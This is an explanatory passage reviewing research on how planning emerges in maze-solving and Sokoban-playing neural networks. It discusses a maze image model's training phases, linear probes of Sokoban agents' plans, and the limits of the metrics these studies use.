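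Current recurrent solvers do better on mazes with more than one shortest path. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports about 94% accuracy on 30 × 30 mazes for two networks with 6.8 million weights. It also shows how much these scores depend on the labels. An earlier training set included rotated and mirrored copies of each maze and its solution. The copied solutions were still shortest paths, but they didn't follow the rule used to choose among shortest paths in the original mazes. Accuracy fell from 84.6% without the copies to 11.7% with them. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been valid shortest paths, so a low score doesn't always mean that a network can't find them.

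More rounds of computation don't necessarily mean a longer search. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined a related recurrent network on hard mazes. When the network solved a maze, it nearly always had the solution after very few rounds. In some other cases, it moved toward a wrong answer, which threw off the rest of its computation.

### An image model with no visible jump

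Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, followed an image model through 100 epochs, or passes through a training set of a million mazes. The model is a transformer that turns a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture with the path marked in red. During training, it receives a blend of the two pictures,

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁,

where *x*₀ is the unsolved maze, *x*₁ is the solved one, and *t* is a random number between 0 and 1. It has to predict the difference *x*₁ − *x*₀. To solve a new maze, it starts from *x*₀ and adds its predicted changes in ten small steps.

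| Epoch | Training loss | Error of the finished picture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0318 |
| 10 | 0.00035 | 0.0191 |
| 25 | 0.00004 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.000013 | 0.0053 |
| 75 | 0.0000088 | 0.0060 |
| 100 | 0.0000063 | 0.0014 |

Medeiros describes three phases. Until about epoch 25, the model learns to leave walls and open cells unchanged, but its paths remain in fragments. From then until epoch 60, it joins the fragments into connected routes. After that, it removes the remaining flaws. The loss has no long plateau or sudden drop, and Medeiros identifies the phases partly from the pictures and partly from how the decrease in loss slows.

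The loss curve alone is a poor guide to when the model learned to solve mazes. Between 90% and 95% of the pixels don't change, so the model can greatly lower its loss by leaving them alone. It can also read the answer from the blended picture, a shortcut much like the Clever Hans one. At *t* = 0.3, for example, every cell on the path is already pink, so the model only has to make those cells red. It has to find the route itself only when *t* is close to zero.

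The results at epoch 5 support this reading. The finished pictures had no discernible path, and their error was about 26 times the training loss. If the path covers 5% of the picture, leaving it out gives an error of about 0.033, almost exactly what Medeiros measured. The model could evidently complete a faintly visible path long before it could find one.

The error of the finished picture is more informative, but it is still measured pixel by pixel, so a one-cell gap that makes a path useless hardly changes it. Medeiros acknowledges this problem and suggests that future work check whether the paths are connected and correct. A jump in the share of mazes solved could have gone unnoticed without a measurement of that share at each checkpoint. The training set also mixes five maze sizes, which could hide separate jumps at different sizes.

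Medeiros reports one sharp jump, but it happens while the trained model solves a maze, not during training. In 20 test mazes, no part of the path was detectable until *t* = 0.70, and almost all of it was by *t* = 0.72. Medeiros compares this to a sudden insight. A simpler explanation is that the score uses a colour threshold. If a pixel changes steadily from white to red, its green and blue values fall from 1 to 0 in proportion to *t*. A score that counts a pixel as red once those values drop below about 0.3 would detect the whole path at once, near *t* = 0.70 in every maze. Medeiros also noticed faint pink along the entire path in the first three of the ten steps.

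Other image generators also seem to settle on a route early. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) examined two models that generate a video of an agent moving through a maze. In most runs, the first few generation steps fixed a rough route, and the remaining steps mainly improved the picture.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The best record of a plan developing during training comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent must push boxes onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network on puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 board. The network learned from rewards rather than correct solutions, and it had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

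The network has a small vector for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these vectors to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

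The agent also used these plans. Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the vectors to encode the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

To find out when the agent's plans developed during training, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million moves. They trained new probes at each checkpoint, because the correct predictions depend on how the agent behaves at that point. The probes' accuracy improved mostly early on. After 50 million moves, it was still somewhat lower than in the finished agent, so the plans apparently kept improving slightly.

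The researchers compared how readable each checkpoint's plans were with how much it benefited from extra thinking time. They made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, and counted how many additional puzzles it solved out of 1,000. Checkpoints with more readable plans gained more from the extra time. The ability to improve a plan while standing still also appeared early, and the checkpoints that had it solved more puzzles when given time. This is closer to evidence of search than Jirpy's checkpoints are, because it connects the plan to a procedure that continues to improve it.

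This is still a correlation within one training run, and many things improve together early in training. The probes could also have become more accurate simply because the agent began to behave more consistently, making its future moves easier to predict. Bush and colleagues intervened on the finished agent but not on the earlier checkpoints.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some of its weights extend a planned route forward from a box or backward from a target. When the route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form. This is a form of backtracking, which dead-end filling and the backward solution to the path-star graph don't require.

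*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes another agent that also earned credit for partial success, with 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle. The benefit of thinking time rose steeply during the first 70 million moves of training. It then kept growing on hard puzzles but shrank on medium ones. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned better rules of thumb for the medium puzzles and so needed to plan less. The benefit of thinking time can therefore show when planning begins to help, but a later decline doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become worse at planning.
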